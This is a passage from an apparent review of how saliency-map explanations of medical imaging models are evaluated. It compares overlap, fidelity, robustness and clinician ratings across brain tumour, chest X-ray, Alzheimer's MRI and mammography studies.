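Seeing the network's prediction significantly improved the surgeons' accuracy. Adding the heatmap raised it by another 0.8 percentage points, or a fifth of a scan per surgeon, which could easily be chance (p = 0.35). The researchers attribute most of the improvement to surgeons adopting the network's answers. With or without the heatmap, surgeons using the network were not clearly more accurate than the network alone (88%).

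The researchers had chosen SmoothGrad from the same 16 methods for its fidelity, and it also had the highest rating from the six surgeons in the conference study. Its maps still made no measurable difference to the diagnosis. The researchers think the maps lacked the explanations and descriptions of clinical features that would have helped surgeons recognise a wrong prediction.

However, the study was a limited test of error-catching. There were only three errors to catch, and surgeons saw the map after committing to an answer twice, which may have made them reluctant to change it. The result might differ with more errors or with a map shown from the start. The study also tested only one attribution method, so it can't show whether surgeons would have done better using a map with a different fidelity score.

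### Newer networks and newer raters

The glioma network was a small one with six convolutional layers, and newer models may produce different maps. The attribution methods are less dated. According to *SMILE* (2026), which proposes a model with built-in explanations, existing explanation methods for medical models that combine several types of data are mostly applied after training and often based on classic approaches.

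*Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), a more recent study with clinicians, covers a muscle disease instead of brain tumours. Seven radiologists assessed five saliency maps, and none agreed that the maps were specific. They were largely neutral about whether the maps had enough detail and whether they were satisfied overall. The researchers found that the maps could draw attention to regions of interest but were too generic to give radiologists the precise information they wanted. Five maps are too few to establish which computed scores predict a radiologist's opinion, but the criticism of heatmaps here is close to the neurosurgeons'.

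## Chest X-rays: overlap with radiologists' outlines against radiologists' ratings

Overlap with an expert's outline may not be a reliable substitute for the expert's opinion, even though the neurosurgeons rated tumour heatmaps higher when more of the map lay on the tumour. In a 2026 audit of chest X-ray models by the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad (IIIT Hyderabad), radiologists preferred one model's heatmaps although another model's overlapped better with radiologists' outlines. In typical patients, the heatmaps also located disease no better than a fixed picture of where it usually occurs. Researchers had found this same problem six years earlier.

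### An average outline as a rival

In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) tested eight attribution methods on two public collections of chest X-rays. One had 10,675 images with outlines of any pneumothorax, and the other had 14,863 images with boxes around signs of pneumonia. The researchers trained networks to detect each disease, then tested whether the maps located the disease, whether they changed when the network's weights were randomized, whether they stayed similar when the same network was retrained, and whether they stayed similar when a different architecture replaced it.

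To score location, they treated each map as a pixel classifier, with pixels above a chosen cut-off counted as highlighted. Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that lie inside the outline, and recall is the share of the outline that the map highlights. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which covers all cut-offs. A perfect map scores 1, while a map of random values scores roughly the share of the image that the outline covers.

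The researchers also averaged all the outlines from the training and validation images into one picture and used it as the "heatmap" for every test patient. The table compares this averaged picture with the best and worst attribution methods and with networks trained on the outlines.

| Source of the map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth Integrated Gradients (worst method) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
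| Average of earlier outlines | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| XRAI (best method) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Only XRAI beat the average outline on both pneumonia and pneumothorax. The average outline beat the other seven methods on pneumonia. On pneumothorax, it was significantly better than four of those seven and not clearly better or worse than the other three (Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM).

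XRAI adds up attributions within regions of similar pixels, so the image largely determines the shapes in its maps. It failed the randomisation check on both datasets. For the same X-ray, its maps from the trained and randomised networks resembled each other more than its maps of two different patients usually did. Some of XRAI's success may therefore come from the anatomy visible in any X-ray. Anatomy does not explain all of that success, because the maps located both diseases better when the network was trained than when it was randomised.

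XRAI was also the most robust across training runs. On pneumonia, its maps from two separately trained networks had a structural similarity of 0.836, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.802 for two networks trained to locate the disease. But a map that depends little on what a network has learned will look the same after retraining, so this result is hard to count in XRAI's favour.

SmoothGrad, the most accurate method on the brain scans with a known signal, did badly on the chest X-rays. For pneumonia, its maps of a random network overlapped with the boxes better than its maps of the trained one.

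Arun and colleagues found that none of the eight methods met all of their criteria, and they recommend a detection or segmentation network for locating disease. That is good advice, but an outline from a separate network doesn't show which evidence the classifier used, so it can't help an engineer look for shortcuts.

### Lesion size and shape

Adriel Saporta, Pranav Rajpurkar and colleagues added a human benchmark in a 2022 *Nature Machine Intelligence* study. They compared seven attribution methods on ten conditions, using X-rays from CheXpert, a large Stanford collection. Two radiologists outlined the findings to provide the reference. Three others outlined the same findings independently, so the researchers could score both the heatmaps and these outlines against the reference.

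They used intersection over union and the hit rate, a more lenient score that measures how often the map's brightest pixel falls inside the outline. For the human hit rate, the radiologists chose the single point that best represented the finding.

Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121 generally did best, but on average its intersection over union was 24% lower than the radiologists' and its hit rate was 29% lower. The gaps were largest for lung lesions, at 76% and 66% respectively. Grad-CAM had a significantly better intersection over union than the radiologists for two conditions, atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), but its hit rate was not significantly better for any condition. Consolidation often has blurred borders, and the radiologists may have disagreed about where it ended.

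The researchers then tested how the shape of a finding affected Grad-CAM's intersection over union. They rescaled each feature so that its lowest value was 0 and its highest was 1, and fitted a separate regression for each:

| Feature of the finding | Change in intersection over union, lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| Size | +0.57 |
| Elongation | −0.43 |
| Departure from a rectangle | −0.26 |
| Number of separate areas | −0.12 (not significant) |

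Grad-CAM tended to produce one large blob that ignored anatomical boundaries, even when a patient had several separate abnormalities. This probably explains why it did poorly on support devices such as tubes and wires, which are long and thin. The network detected these devices very well (AUROC 0.969), but the heatmap's brightest pixel fell on them only 36% of the time. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that poor localisation can come from either the network or the attribution method.

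Part of the size effect would appear with any map. If an enlarged heart covers 25% of an X-ray and a nodule covers 1%, a dot placed at random hits the heart 25 times as often. The gap between the dot's hit rate and a radiologist's would also be larger for the nodule. Comparing Grad-CAM with a baseline like the average outline would show how much of the effect is specific to Grad-CAM.

The researchers also suggest that maps may be safer to use when the model is confident, because confidence rose with intersection over union (a Spearman correlation of 0.285). That calculation included false alarms, which have no finding for the map to overlap. When they looked only at genuine findings, they found a positive correlation between confidence and hit rate for only four of the ten conditions. Rajpurkar said in Eurasia Review's *Common Approach To Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready For Prime Time* that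 the maps could not yet validate individual clinical decisions.

More recent results look similar. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) reports that Grad-CAM's peak fell inside the outline for 57.5% of 520 CheXpert findings on a DenseNet-121 and 38.1% on a vision transformer, compared with 88.8% for radiologists. The DenseNet's rate was 32.7% on X-rays from two Vietnamese hospitals, but 96.4% for enlarged hearts at the hospital that supplied the training data. An enlarged heart is big and always in roughly the same place, so marking the same point on every X-ray might have scored nearly as well.

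### Four models that answer in words

The Hyderabad audit, accepted by the MICCAI conference for 2026, tested vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in words. The models were MAIRA-2, which writes X-ray reports; MedGemma-4B, a medical model from Google; LLaVA-1.5, a general-purpose model; and LLaVA-Med-1.5, a medical version of LLaVA.

The New Indian Express reported the results, as did iXBT in a Russian-language article, *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* ("Medical AI has learned to draw beautiful heatmaps"). Neither report gives the overlap scores or the radiologists' ratings, so the size of the differences is unclear.

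The researchers compared the models' heatmaps with radiologists' markings on three public datasets and an extra group of patients with pneumothorax. MAIRA-2 had the most overlap, followed by MedGemma and then the two LLaVA models.

MAIRA-2 may have had an advantage because its training taught it something about where radiologists mark disease. The model can draw boxes around the findings it reports (*MAIRA-2*, 2024). *Anatomy-Grounded Weakly Supervised Prompt Tuning for Chest X-ray Latent Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that half of MS-CXR, a public dataset with radiologists' boxes, was in MAIRA-2's training data. On a different collection, the model produced no box for 129 of 443 image-and-text pairs. The news reports don't name the audit's public datasets, so it is unclear whether MAIRA-2 was trained on some of the test images.

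### Why typical cases favour a template

According to iXBT, the models' heatmaps were no more accurate on typical cases than simple anatomical templates built from averaged data. The simplest such template is the average outline that Arun and colleagues used, which is the same for every patient, whatever their X-ray shows.

An invented example shows how a template can do so well. Suppose the air in a pneumothorax lies at the top of the right lung in 45% of patients, the top of the left lung in 40%, the base of the right lung in 10% and the base of the left lung in 5%. The template gives the four zones these weights. A model that uses the image puts 0.4 of its importance on the correct zone, the one containing the air, and 0.2 on each of the others. A third map shades all four zones evenly. The table shows the average share of each map's importance that falls on the correct zone.

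| Map | Air at the top (typical) | Air at the base (atypical) | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| Model that uses the image | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Even shading | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

On typical cases, the template scores slightly higher than a model that finds the correct zone every time. Over all patients, the two score almost the same because typical cases account for most of the average. A dataset of mostly typical cases can therefore hardly distinguish a model that uses the X-ray to locate disease from one that has only learned where the disease usually is.

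iXBT draws a stronger conclusion, that the models often highlighted the zone where a disease is statistically more common instead of its actual location in that patient. This may be true, but a tie on typical cases doesn't establish it, since the model in the example also fails to beat the template there.

The atypical cases are more informative. When a finding differed markedly from the average picture, MAIRA-2 and MedGemma reportedly showed localisation tied to the individual image, while the LLaVA models did not. But a template is easy to beat on these cases, because they are the ones it gets wrong. In the example, uniform shading scores 0.25 against the template's 0.08 without using the image. A tougher comparison would include uniform shading of the lungs, or the shifted copies of radiologists' boxes in *Attention Without Grounding*. The news reports don't mention a control of this kind.

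The audit also found that localisation got worse when the researchers removed diagnostic information. Syed Faizan, the principal investigator, told The New Indian Express that the models may diagnose first and then use the diagnosis to place the heatmap. If so, the name of a disease may simply supply its usual location. But radiologists also search an X-ray differently when they have been asked about a pneumothorax. Comparing typical and atypical cases would help test whether the name only supplies a location. If it does, removing it should worsen localisation mostly in typical cases and might even improve it in atypical ones.

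A heatmap that changes with the question may still not depend on the X-ray. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), written by the developers of a radiology model, reports that questions about pneumothorax and rib fractures produce different heatmaps for the same X-ray, each focused on the relevant anatomy. Software that stored one template heatmap per disease would do this too, without using the X-ray.

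The same pattern appears when researchers ask a model to locate findings. *Beyond Diagnosis* (Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4 did well on findings with a fixed anatomical position and struggled with those whose position varies. MedGemma did worst on every finding there, although it came second of four in the Hyderabad audit. A model's ability to name a location may differ from what its attention heatmap suggests, and the two studies compared MedGemma with different models.

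Fixed patterns do well on CT too. *Normal Guidance is what Attention Needs* (2026) covers models that learn from a label for the whole scan and use attention to pick out the relevant slices. On chest CT, none of the existing models had an AUROC above 0.69 for finding those slices. A bell-shaped curve centred on the middle slice, adjusted only for the length of the scan, scored 0.78. The paper's own method beat the curve by at least 0.08, so learning from the image can help. But comparing the older models only with each other would not have shown how poorly they did.

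### Templates that clean up a heatmap

*Clinical domain knowledge derived template improves post hoc AI explanations* describes using a template to improve heatmaps rather than test them. The researchers use one radiologist's outline to generate a template of the areas where pneumothorax may occur. They then lay it over a heatmap and remove everything outside its boundaries.

This filtering may help a reader who only wants to know where to look, but it removes evidence that anyone checking the model would need. In the earlier four-region example, a template covering the lung would delete the hospital marker from the faithful map A and raise the lesion's share of the map's importance from 20% to 67%. The classifier would still rely on the marker, but its map would no longer show it. Filtering could also remove a correct highlight in a patient whose air had collected somewhere unusual.

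### Why did the radiologists prefer MedGemma?

Two radiologists judged heatmaps in a reader study that reportedly covered 124 cases. They rated MedGemma higher, although MAIRA-2 overlapped better with the outlines.

The researchers suggest that this is because radiologists also examine the tissue around an abnormality to judge how far the disease extends. A broader heatmap could be more useful than one that fits tightly over the suspected lesion. This makes sense for a pneumothorax, whose extent matters for treatment. But a heatmap covering half the lung would do little to narrow a radiologist's search for a small nodule.

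If the suggestion is right, it is a problem for both overlap and complexity scores. Suppose a lesion covers 4 of an X-ray's 100 cells. One map spreads its importance evenly over those 4 cells, and another spreads it evenly over 16 cells that cover the lesion and the tissue around it. A third map spreads its importance evenly over 4 cells in the opposite lung.

| Score | Better | Tight map | Broad map | Tight map, wrong lung |
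|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection over union | higher | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Relevance mass accuracy | higher | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Entropy (nats) | lower | 1.39 | 2.77 | 1.39 |
| Gini index | higher | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.96 |

A radiologist who wants to see the surrounding tissue would rank the broad map first, but all four scores rank the tight map above it. The complexity scores even rank the map of the wrong lung above the broad one. Overlap and complexity scores both penalise breadth, for separate reasons, so their agreement here doesn't show that the tight map better meets this radiologist's needs.

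The ratings have other possible explanations. A broad map is more likely to include the lesion, so it may look less wrong when its centre is off target. MAIRA-2 and MedGemma are different models, so their maps probably differed in more than breadth. If the radiologists also saw the models' answers, a better answer might have made its map more convincing. The news reports don't give the agreement between the two radiologists, and with so few raters, one person's taste could account for much of the result.

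Showing radiologists the same heatmap at several widths would isolate the effect of breadth, but it would still only measure preference. iXBT says the broader map may be more *convincing* to a doctor, whereas The New Indian Express says it may be more *useful*. Establishing that it is more useful would require an experiment in which doctors use the maps to make decisions, since the heatmaps the neurosurgeons liked best made no measurable difference to their diagnoses.

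The *Harrison.Rad* developers also object to overlap scores. They say intersection over union is the wrong measure for attention maps, because a model can attend to the right region without tracing the lesion's edge. They have an interest in lenient scoring because their product displays such maps, but the point is sound. The hit rate partly addresses it by ignoring the edge, and a margin around the outline would allow for nearby tissue. Both need a fixed template as a baseline, because lenient scoring makes it easier for such a template to do well.

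Google has since released a successor to the MedGemma model in the audit, according to PC-Tablet's *Google Releases MedGemma 2 for Clinical Tools and Offline Care*, so the ratings may not apply to the newer model's maps.

### Combining overlap with a test of the model

The Hyderabad audit compared the heatmaps' overlap with radiologists' outlines against radiologists' ratings. It did not test fidelity or complexity scores, so it can't show whether a fidelity score would have ranked the four models in the same order as the radiologists did. Other studies of chest X-ray models have measured fidelity and localisation together.

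*Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (May 2026) scores maps only on cases where editing the image inside the expert's box has shown that the model's answer depends on that region. The researchers turn each map into a region and measure its intersection over union with the box, so the overlap score measures fidelity as well as localisation.

To turn a map into a region, the researchers have to decide how much of it to keep. In one comparison, they tried 11 cut-offs for each method and model, from the brightest half of the image to the brightest 1%, and chose the one with the best average overlap on 144 separate questions. This is fairer than using a single cut-off for all methods, since diffuse and sharp maps need different cut-offs. But the score doesn't describe the map a doctor would see; for example, a map that shades half the lung may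 score well after the cut-off reduces it to a small patch.

Even in these selected cases, the box may not contain all the evidence. If the model also compares the finding with the other lung, a faithful map should highlight both sides, which will reduce its overlap with the box.

*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) tests the models without heatmaps. The researchers hide the region a radiologist has marked and count how often the answer changes, with masks over matched anatomy as a control. On 452 cases from MS-CXR, the systems that ignored the image had a rate of zero for every finding. A vision-language model that ignores the image may still have attention weights that can be shown as a heatmap. If those weights follow the usual position of a disease, the heatmap could overlap well with a radiologist's outline even though the X-ray did not affect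 the answer.

The models that failed the audit in *Attention Without Grounding* include three versions of MedGemma-4B, the model the Hyderabad radiologists rated higher than MAIRA-2. The audit measured overlap with boxes in 637 cases and with 643 of the detailed outlines that Saporta and colleagues released. The versions and heatmaps may differ from those in Hyderabad, but a radiologist's preference for MedGemma's maps does not establish that the maps show what the model used.

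## UK Biobank and ADNI: seven metrics tested against clinical evidence

*Establishing the robustness metric as a scalable proxy for clinical relevance* (*Medical Image Analysis*, June 2026) tested whether seven metrics used to grade heatmaps agree with clinical evidence. The researchers applied the metrics to eight attribution methods, using several network architectures and two prediction tasks on brain MRI from UK Biobank and ADNI. Many widely used metrics had a negligible correlation with the clinical evidence. The only metric that did well throughout was robustness across training runs, which measures how similar the heatmaps stay when the network is retrained.

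The paper's abstract doesn't list the other six metrics or include correlation coefficients. The six probably included fidelity or complexity scores, and if so, each of those scores fell short in at least one part of the study.

### Three kinds of clinical evidence

The first benchmark was voxel-based morphometry, which compares the amount of brain tissue at each point across many people. Software aligns the scans to a template, estimates how much grey matter each voxel contains and runs a statistical test at every voxel. For Alzheimer's disease, the resulting map shows where patients as a group have less tissue than healthy people.

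The second yardstick, regional volumetric associations, is coarser. Software measures the volume of each named structure, such as the hippocampus, and researchers test how strongly that volume is related to the diagnosis or another outcome the network predicts. A good map should give more importance to structures with stronger associations. The third yardstick is the judgment of expert radiologists.

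If a metric is a good proxy for clinical relevance, attribution methods that score well on it should produce maps that agree better with this evidence. Eight methods is a small sample for testing this. If the researchers averaged each method's results and correlated the eight averages, a correlation of 0.8 would have a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 0.96, and a correlation of 0 would have one from about −0.7 to 0.7. Using several architectures and two tasks adds data points, but they aren't independent because the same eight methods appear in each.

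A fidelity score can also be accurate and still disagree with the clinical evidence, for instance if the network relies on the edge of the brain mask. Morphometry tests each voxel separately, so it would miss a suppressor region, which improves prediction only in combination with other regions. The negligible correlations are evidence against using those metrics to judge clinical relevance, whatever they measure about the network.

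### A score that depends on the architecture

The study's second level tested whether a metric's scores depend more on the network's architecture than on the quality of the maps, and they often did. This may be partly because, as with deletion, the best score any map can get depends on how concentrated the model's evidence is.

This kind of confounding can make a useless metric look excellent. The invented example below applies three attribution methods to two networks, and higher is better for both numbers.

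| Method | Network 1, metric | Network 1, agreement with anatomy | Network 2, metric | Network 2, agreement with anatomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| B | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| C | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The metric and the agreement with anatomy have a correlation of 0.97 across all six pairs of numbers. Within each network, however, the correlation is −1, so choosing a method by the metric would mean picking C, the worst one, both times. The overall correlation is high only because network 1 has higher values for everything.

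The robustness score reportedly avoided this problem and reflected the attribution method. Other research suggests that this won't hold for every kind of model. In *Agree to Disagree*, Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed retrained several kinds of model on images of handwritten digits and explained them all with SHAP, which estimates Shapley values. On their consistency measure, which runs from 0 to 1, the neural networks scored between 0 and 0.22, while a support vector machine, an older type of classifier whose training involves less randomness, scored 0.94. Since every model was explained with the same method, the difference came from the models. The two findings are compatible if the architectures in the brain MRI study, all of them deep learning models, were about equally sensitive to their starting values.

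### Calculating robustness across training runs

The general procedure is simple. A developer trains the same architecture several times, changing only the random starting values, and produces a map of the same scan from each trained network. Software then compares every pair of maps:

robustness = average over pairs of runs (a, b) of similarity(map from run a, map from run b)

The abstract doesn't specify the measure of similarity. Suppose it is ordinary correlation, and three runs divide the importance among four regions of a scan as follows:

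| Run | Region 1 | Region 2 | Region 3 | Region 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 |

The correlation is 0.97 between runs 1 and 2, −0.07 between runs 1 and 3, and 0.16 between runs 2 and 3. The robustness score is the average of these three correlations, 0.36.

Unlike entropy and the Gini index, this score depends on where the importance lies. Shuffling the pixels of each map separately would destroy the agreement between runs that it measures. But shuffling all the maps in the same way would leave it unchanged, so the score can't show whether the runs agree on the right location.

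The study's third level covered computing time and the stability of the metrics themselves, and the abstract reports that robustness was computationally efficient. Robustness requires retraining the network, but it could still be efficient because the same training runs serve all the maps. For eight methods and 1,000 scans, a deletion test with 20 steps runs the network 160,000 times, while a robustness test with five training runs needs four additional networks and 40,000 maps. The abstract doesn't state whether the researchers counted the training time, which is considerable for 3D networks. A hospital that buys a finished model has only one trained copy, so it can't calculate the score and would have to get it from the developer.

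### Why stable maps could match the anatomy

There is a mathematical reason to expect some link between robustness and agreement with morphometry. Suppose researchers compare the maps from many training runs with one fixed reference, using ordinary correlation. Then:

average correlation with the reference ≤ √(average correlation between runs)

Maps that differ between runs can't all closely match the same target. If the average correlation between runs is 0.36, the maps' average correlation with a morphometry map, or any other fixed picture, cannot exceed 0.6. If the runs correlate at 0.04, the limit is 0.2.

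Robustness is therefore necessary for close agreement with the morphometry but doesn't guarantee it. If several of the eight methods produce noisy maps that change with every run, their poor agreement alone could create a correlation between robustness and clinical agreement. That correlation would still help exclude bad methods, but it would be a weak reason to trust the stable ones.

Earlier work also fits the study's conclusion. Cho and Wallraven, in *Do pre-processing and augmentation help explainability?*, trained networks to predict age from 1,452 brain scans, with 100 random seeds (numbers that fix the random choices made in training) for each of four training setups. They counted the voxels that Guided Backpropagation highlighted in more than half of the runs. The runs agreed most when software had aligned the brains to a common template (registration) and training included randomly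 flipped and distorted copies. In that setup, the maps emphasised the ventricles, brain stem and thalamus, all of which earlier research links to ageing. Without registration, they mostly emphasised the occipital lobe at the back of the brain.

The more stable heatmaps also highlighted more plausible anatomy, but both results could come from aligning the scans. Guided Backpropagation tends to highlight edges, whatever the network has learned. Alignment puts the ventricles in the same place in every scan, so their sharp edges remain when the maps are averaged. Cho and Wallraven averaged each network's maps over 146 people before comparing runs.

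*Consistent explainable image quality assessment for medical imaging*, which covers detecting image faults instead of disease, also reports heatmaps that are both stable and accurately located. The brightest point of maps from one attribution method, NormGrad, fell in the right place in 86% of cases on chest X-rays and 78% on heart images, with little difference between reproduced models. The X-ray task was to find foreign objects, so a network had few other regions it could use. Alzheimer's disease changes many parts of the brain at once, so retrained networks have more regions they could rely on.

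### How much maps change after retraining

The review *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* found that 62 of 75 studies had not evaluated robustness in any form, including robustness to changes in the data or preprocessing. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging*, a 2026 review, found that only four of 32 studies evaluated their maps quantitatively.

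When researchers retrain a network, the maps often change a lot. *Visualization approach to assess the robustness of neural networks* (2019) examined a network that detects Alzheimer's disease from images of grey matter. The maps mark where adding grey matter back would make the network classify a patient as healthy. The researchers trained the network five times on the same data and five times on different splits of the data. The maps' average similarity, measured by brain region, was 0.69 for the same data and 0.65 for different splits, so changing the data added little to the variation caused by a new random start. The maps differed more between trained networks than between patients. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022) notes that the network's accuracy did not change across these runs.

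Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Biomarker Research*, trained a network ten times on scans of 166 people with Alzheimer's disease and 512 healthy people. They used the intraclass correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement, to measure how well heatmaps from six attribution methods, including Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation, agreed across runs. No method scored above 0.5. In one example, the same area counted as evidence for the diagnosis in one run and against it in another. But the networks' accuracy was only 0.75, which is what a network would get by calling everyone healthy if the test set had the same mix of people. The networks may therefore have learned little about the disease, which could explain why their heatmaps disagreed.

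On chest X-rays, Watson and colleagues retrained a DenseNet-121 that detects oedema, or fluid in the lungs. They measured consistency by training a simple classifier to guess which of two networks had produced a map:

consistency = 1 − average over pairs of 2 × |classifier accuracy − 0.5|

Consistency is 1 when the classifier can only guess, with an accuracy of 50%, and 0 when it is always right. The X-ray networks had a consistency of 0.33 with SHAP and 0.17 with Integrated Gradients, which correspond to average classifier accuracies of about 83% and 92%.

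This measure is very strict. If one network's maps were always slightly brighter at a single pixel, the classifier could identify them every time from that pixel, and the consistency would be 0 even if a doctor could see no difference. A low value proves that the maps differ systematically, but not that they highlight different anatomy.

Watson and colleagues also compared consistency with infidelity across their experiments and found a correlation of 0.4. Lower infidelity is better, so if anything, the more consistent models had slightly worse fidelity scores. The comparison mixes different networks and two datasets, and infidelity depends on the scale of the maps and outputs. Still, the result suggests that neither score can replace the other.

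### When different maps are both correct

Two equally accurate networks may use different evidence. If one relies on the hippocampus and the other on the ventricles, a faithful attribution method should produce different maps for them, so its robustness score will be low. An edge detector would get a perfect score because its map doesn't depend on the network.

Shi and colleagues try to reduce this problem by comparing saliency scores with the same rank in each map. However, comparing only the maps cannot show whether a difference came from the networks or from the attribution method.

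Watson and colleagues attribute the inconsistent maps to the networks. They found inconsistency with both a gradient-based method and one that alters the input, so a fault in one attribution method is a less likely explanation. They also compared the layers of networks trained from different seeds on handwritten digits. The final layers were very similar, but a middle layer differed considerably. This is reasonable evidence that retrained networks learn different features, though networks could also represent the same part of an image in different ways.

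*Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023) notes that a refitted model may learn very different features, which may or may not be desirable. It is probably undesirable for a company that updates its software every few months, since doctors would see the explanation for the same scan change with each update. But choosing an attribution method with more stable maps would hide the change in the network, just as choosing a more plausible map hides a shortcut.

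The opposite problem arises when every training run learns the same shortcut. Tinauer and colleagues concluded that skull stripping had left usable traces in scans from ADNI, one of the two datasets in the validation study. If every retrained network relies on those traces, a faithful heatmap method will highlight the edge of the brain each time and get a high robustness score.

The parameter-randomisation check would solve part of this. The table shows how robustness and randomisation would judge four idealised maps of Alzheimer's scans.

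| Map | Stays similar after retraining | Changes when weights are randomised | Highlights the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge detector | yes | no | only by coincidence |
| Faithful map, all runs use the mask edge | yes | yes | no |
| Faithful map, runs use different signs of disease | no | yes | yes |
| Faithful map, all runs use the hippocampus | yes | yes | yes |

Randomisation identifies the edge detector. It also shows that the faithful map of varying networks depends on what those networks learned, although the map would fail on the robustness score. Randomisation can't distinguish the mask edge from the hippocampus. Researchers need scans from elsewhere to do that, or tasks with a known signal, like those of Siegel and colleagues.

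The robustness and randomisation checks are most informative when they use the same measure of similarity. Suppose a method's maps have a similarity of 0.80 across trained networks and 0.75 between a trained network and a randomised one. Most of the 0.80 then comes from the image. A method with values of 0.60 and 0.10 is less robust, but much more of its agreement depends on training. XRAI's maps of chest X-rays fit the first pattern, since they were robust but failed the randomisation check. Parameter randomisation may be one of the six metrics not named in the validation study's abstract, but the study's main result is about robustness alone.

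### What a group shows about one patient

Morphometry describes a group. Alzheimer's disease usually shrinks the hippocampus early, but in some patients the worst damage is at the back of the brain. For such a patient, a map that highlighted the hippocampus would match the group's morphometry better than a correct map would.

If software displayed the morphometry map as the "saliency map" for every patient, whatever the network or the scan, it would be perfectly robust and agree perfectly with the morphometry. It would probably also agree well with the regional volumes. The same weakness let an average outline compete with real heatmaps on chest X-rays. Only the radiologists could have penalised such a map, and only if they compared it with the individual patient's scan. The abstract doesn't report what they saw or how many took part.

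The alignment with radiologists' judgments is therefore the most important of the three results for clinical use. But those judgments, like the neurosurgeons' ratings, measure plausibility rather than fidelity.

Group-level agreement is more relevant to a scientist studying the disease. If retrained networks use different signs of a disease, averaging their maps may give a fuller picture of what predicts it, though the average no longer explains any single network. *The utility of explainable AI for MRI analysis* (2025) used two ensembles, or groups of models, to predict age. It related the resulting maps to known structural features of the ageing brain because highlighted voxels don't reveal which biological feature they represent. A bright area beside a ventricle, for example, could reflect the size of the ventricle or damage to the tissue next to it.

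### A score based on Alzheimer's pathology

In *A Quantitative Evaluation Protocol*, Chakroborty and Liu (2026) weight each brain region by its importance in Alzheimer's disease, drawing the weights from research on the disease's pathology. They then measure how well a map's distribution of importance matches those weights. This is more direct than looking for a metric that predicts clinical relevance.

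They designed the protocol partly to improve on "top-k" overlap, which counts how many of a map's k brightest regions are on a list of relevant ones. In an invented example, the hippocampus has a weight of 4, the temporal cortex 3, the parietal cortex 2 and the motor cortex 1. One map ranks the regions in this order, and another swaps the hippocampus and the parietal cortex. Both maps have the same three regions at the top, so both have a top-3 overlap of 100%, but their rank correlations with the weights are 1 and 0.2.

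Chakroborty and Liu tested five gradient-based methods on one pre-trained 3D DenseNet. Grad-CAM++ was unstable and matched the pathology poorly. Backpropagation and Guided Backpropagation did best, and the researchers say they prioritise clinically significant biomarkers.

The success of Guided Backpropagation needs checking because the method failed the randomisation check in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, where its maps were also among those most like an edge detector's output. The hippocampus has a conspicuous border on MRI because it lies next to a fluid-filled ventricle. *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* also reports that LRP and Guided Backpropagation can identify homogeneous regions such as the hippocampus but not heterogeneous ones such as the folds of the cortex. A scoring system that gives the hippocampus a high weight could therefore favour Guided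 Backpropagation even if the network had learned nothing about Alzheimer's disease. Scoring the method's maps of a randomised DenseNet against the same regional weights would show how much of the match comes from training.

The robustness score might well favour Guided Backpropagation too, since maps that follow the anatomy change little after retraining. If so, agreement between the two evaluations would not independently confirm that its maps are good. The pathology weights are also the same for every patient, so this protocol shares morphometry's difficulty with unusual cases.

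Unlike robustness, Chakroborty and Liu's approach needs only one trained network, so a hospital could apply it to a model it had already bought, provided it had access to the model's gradients. The approach also explicitly measures agreement with an expert account of the disease. A robustness score measures repeatability, and its link to clinical meaning rests on a correlation from one study.

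## Mammography: scoring explanations on four separate criteria

*Evaluating Explainability* proposes four separate scores, for consistency, plausibility, fidelity and usefulness, whereas the UK Biobank and ADNI study looked for a single metric that could predict clinical relevance. Miguel Lago, Ghada Zamzmi, Brandon Eich and Jana Delfino, all at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), released the paper as a preprint in June 2025 and published it in *Bioengineering* in January 2026. The FDA regulates medical imaging software in the United States, but the paper includes a disclaimer that it does not represent the agency's policy.

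Consistency here means a map stays similar after small changes to the image, not after retraining. The framework divides usefulness into interpretability (whether a clinician can understand the explanation) and clinical relevance (whether it helps with the task). For example, if a model grades breast density, its map should highlight dense tissue. A map that highlighted a suspicious lump would not help with that task, however well it matched a radiologist's outline.

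The framework has no complexity score, although the researchers drew on Quantus, a software toolkit that includes one. They still worry about overloading readers, and cite an experiment in which people took 140% longer with an elaborate visual explanation than with ordinary heatmaps. Adding interactive arrows to the elaborate version cut response times by 30% and raised accuracy by 30%. Readers' speed and accuracy test whether an explanation is simple enough more directly than a heatmap's entropy does.

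### A lesion detector tested on synthetic mammograms

The researchers tested the first three criteria on 150 computer-generated mammograms, half of which contained one lesion. Software had placed the lesions, so their exact locations were known. The model was Faster R-CNN, a network that draws boxes around objects. It had trained on fatty breasts with lesions 7 mm in radius, where it reached a perfect AUROC of 1, but it did worse as breast density increased. The researchers used smaller lesions, 5 mm in radius, for the test so that the model would make some mistakes.

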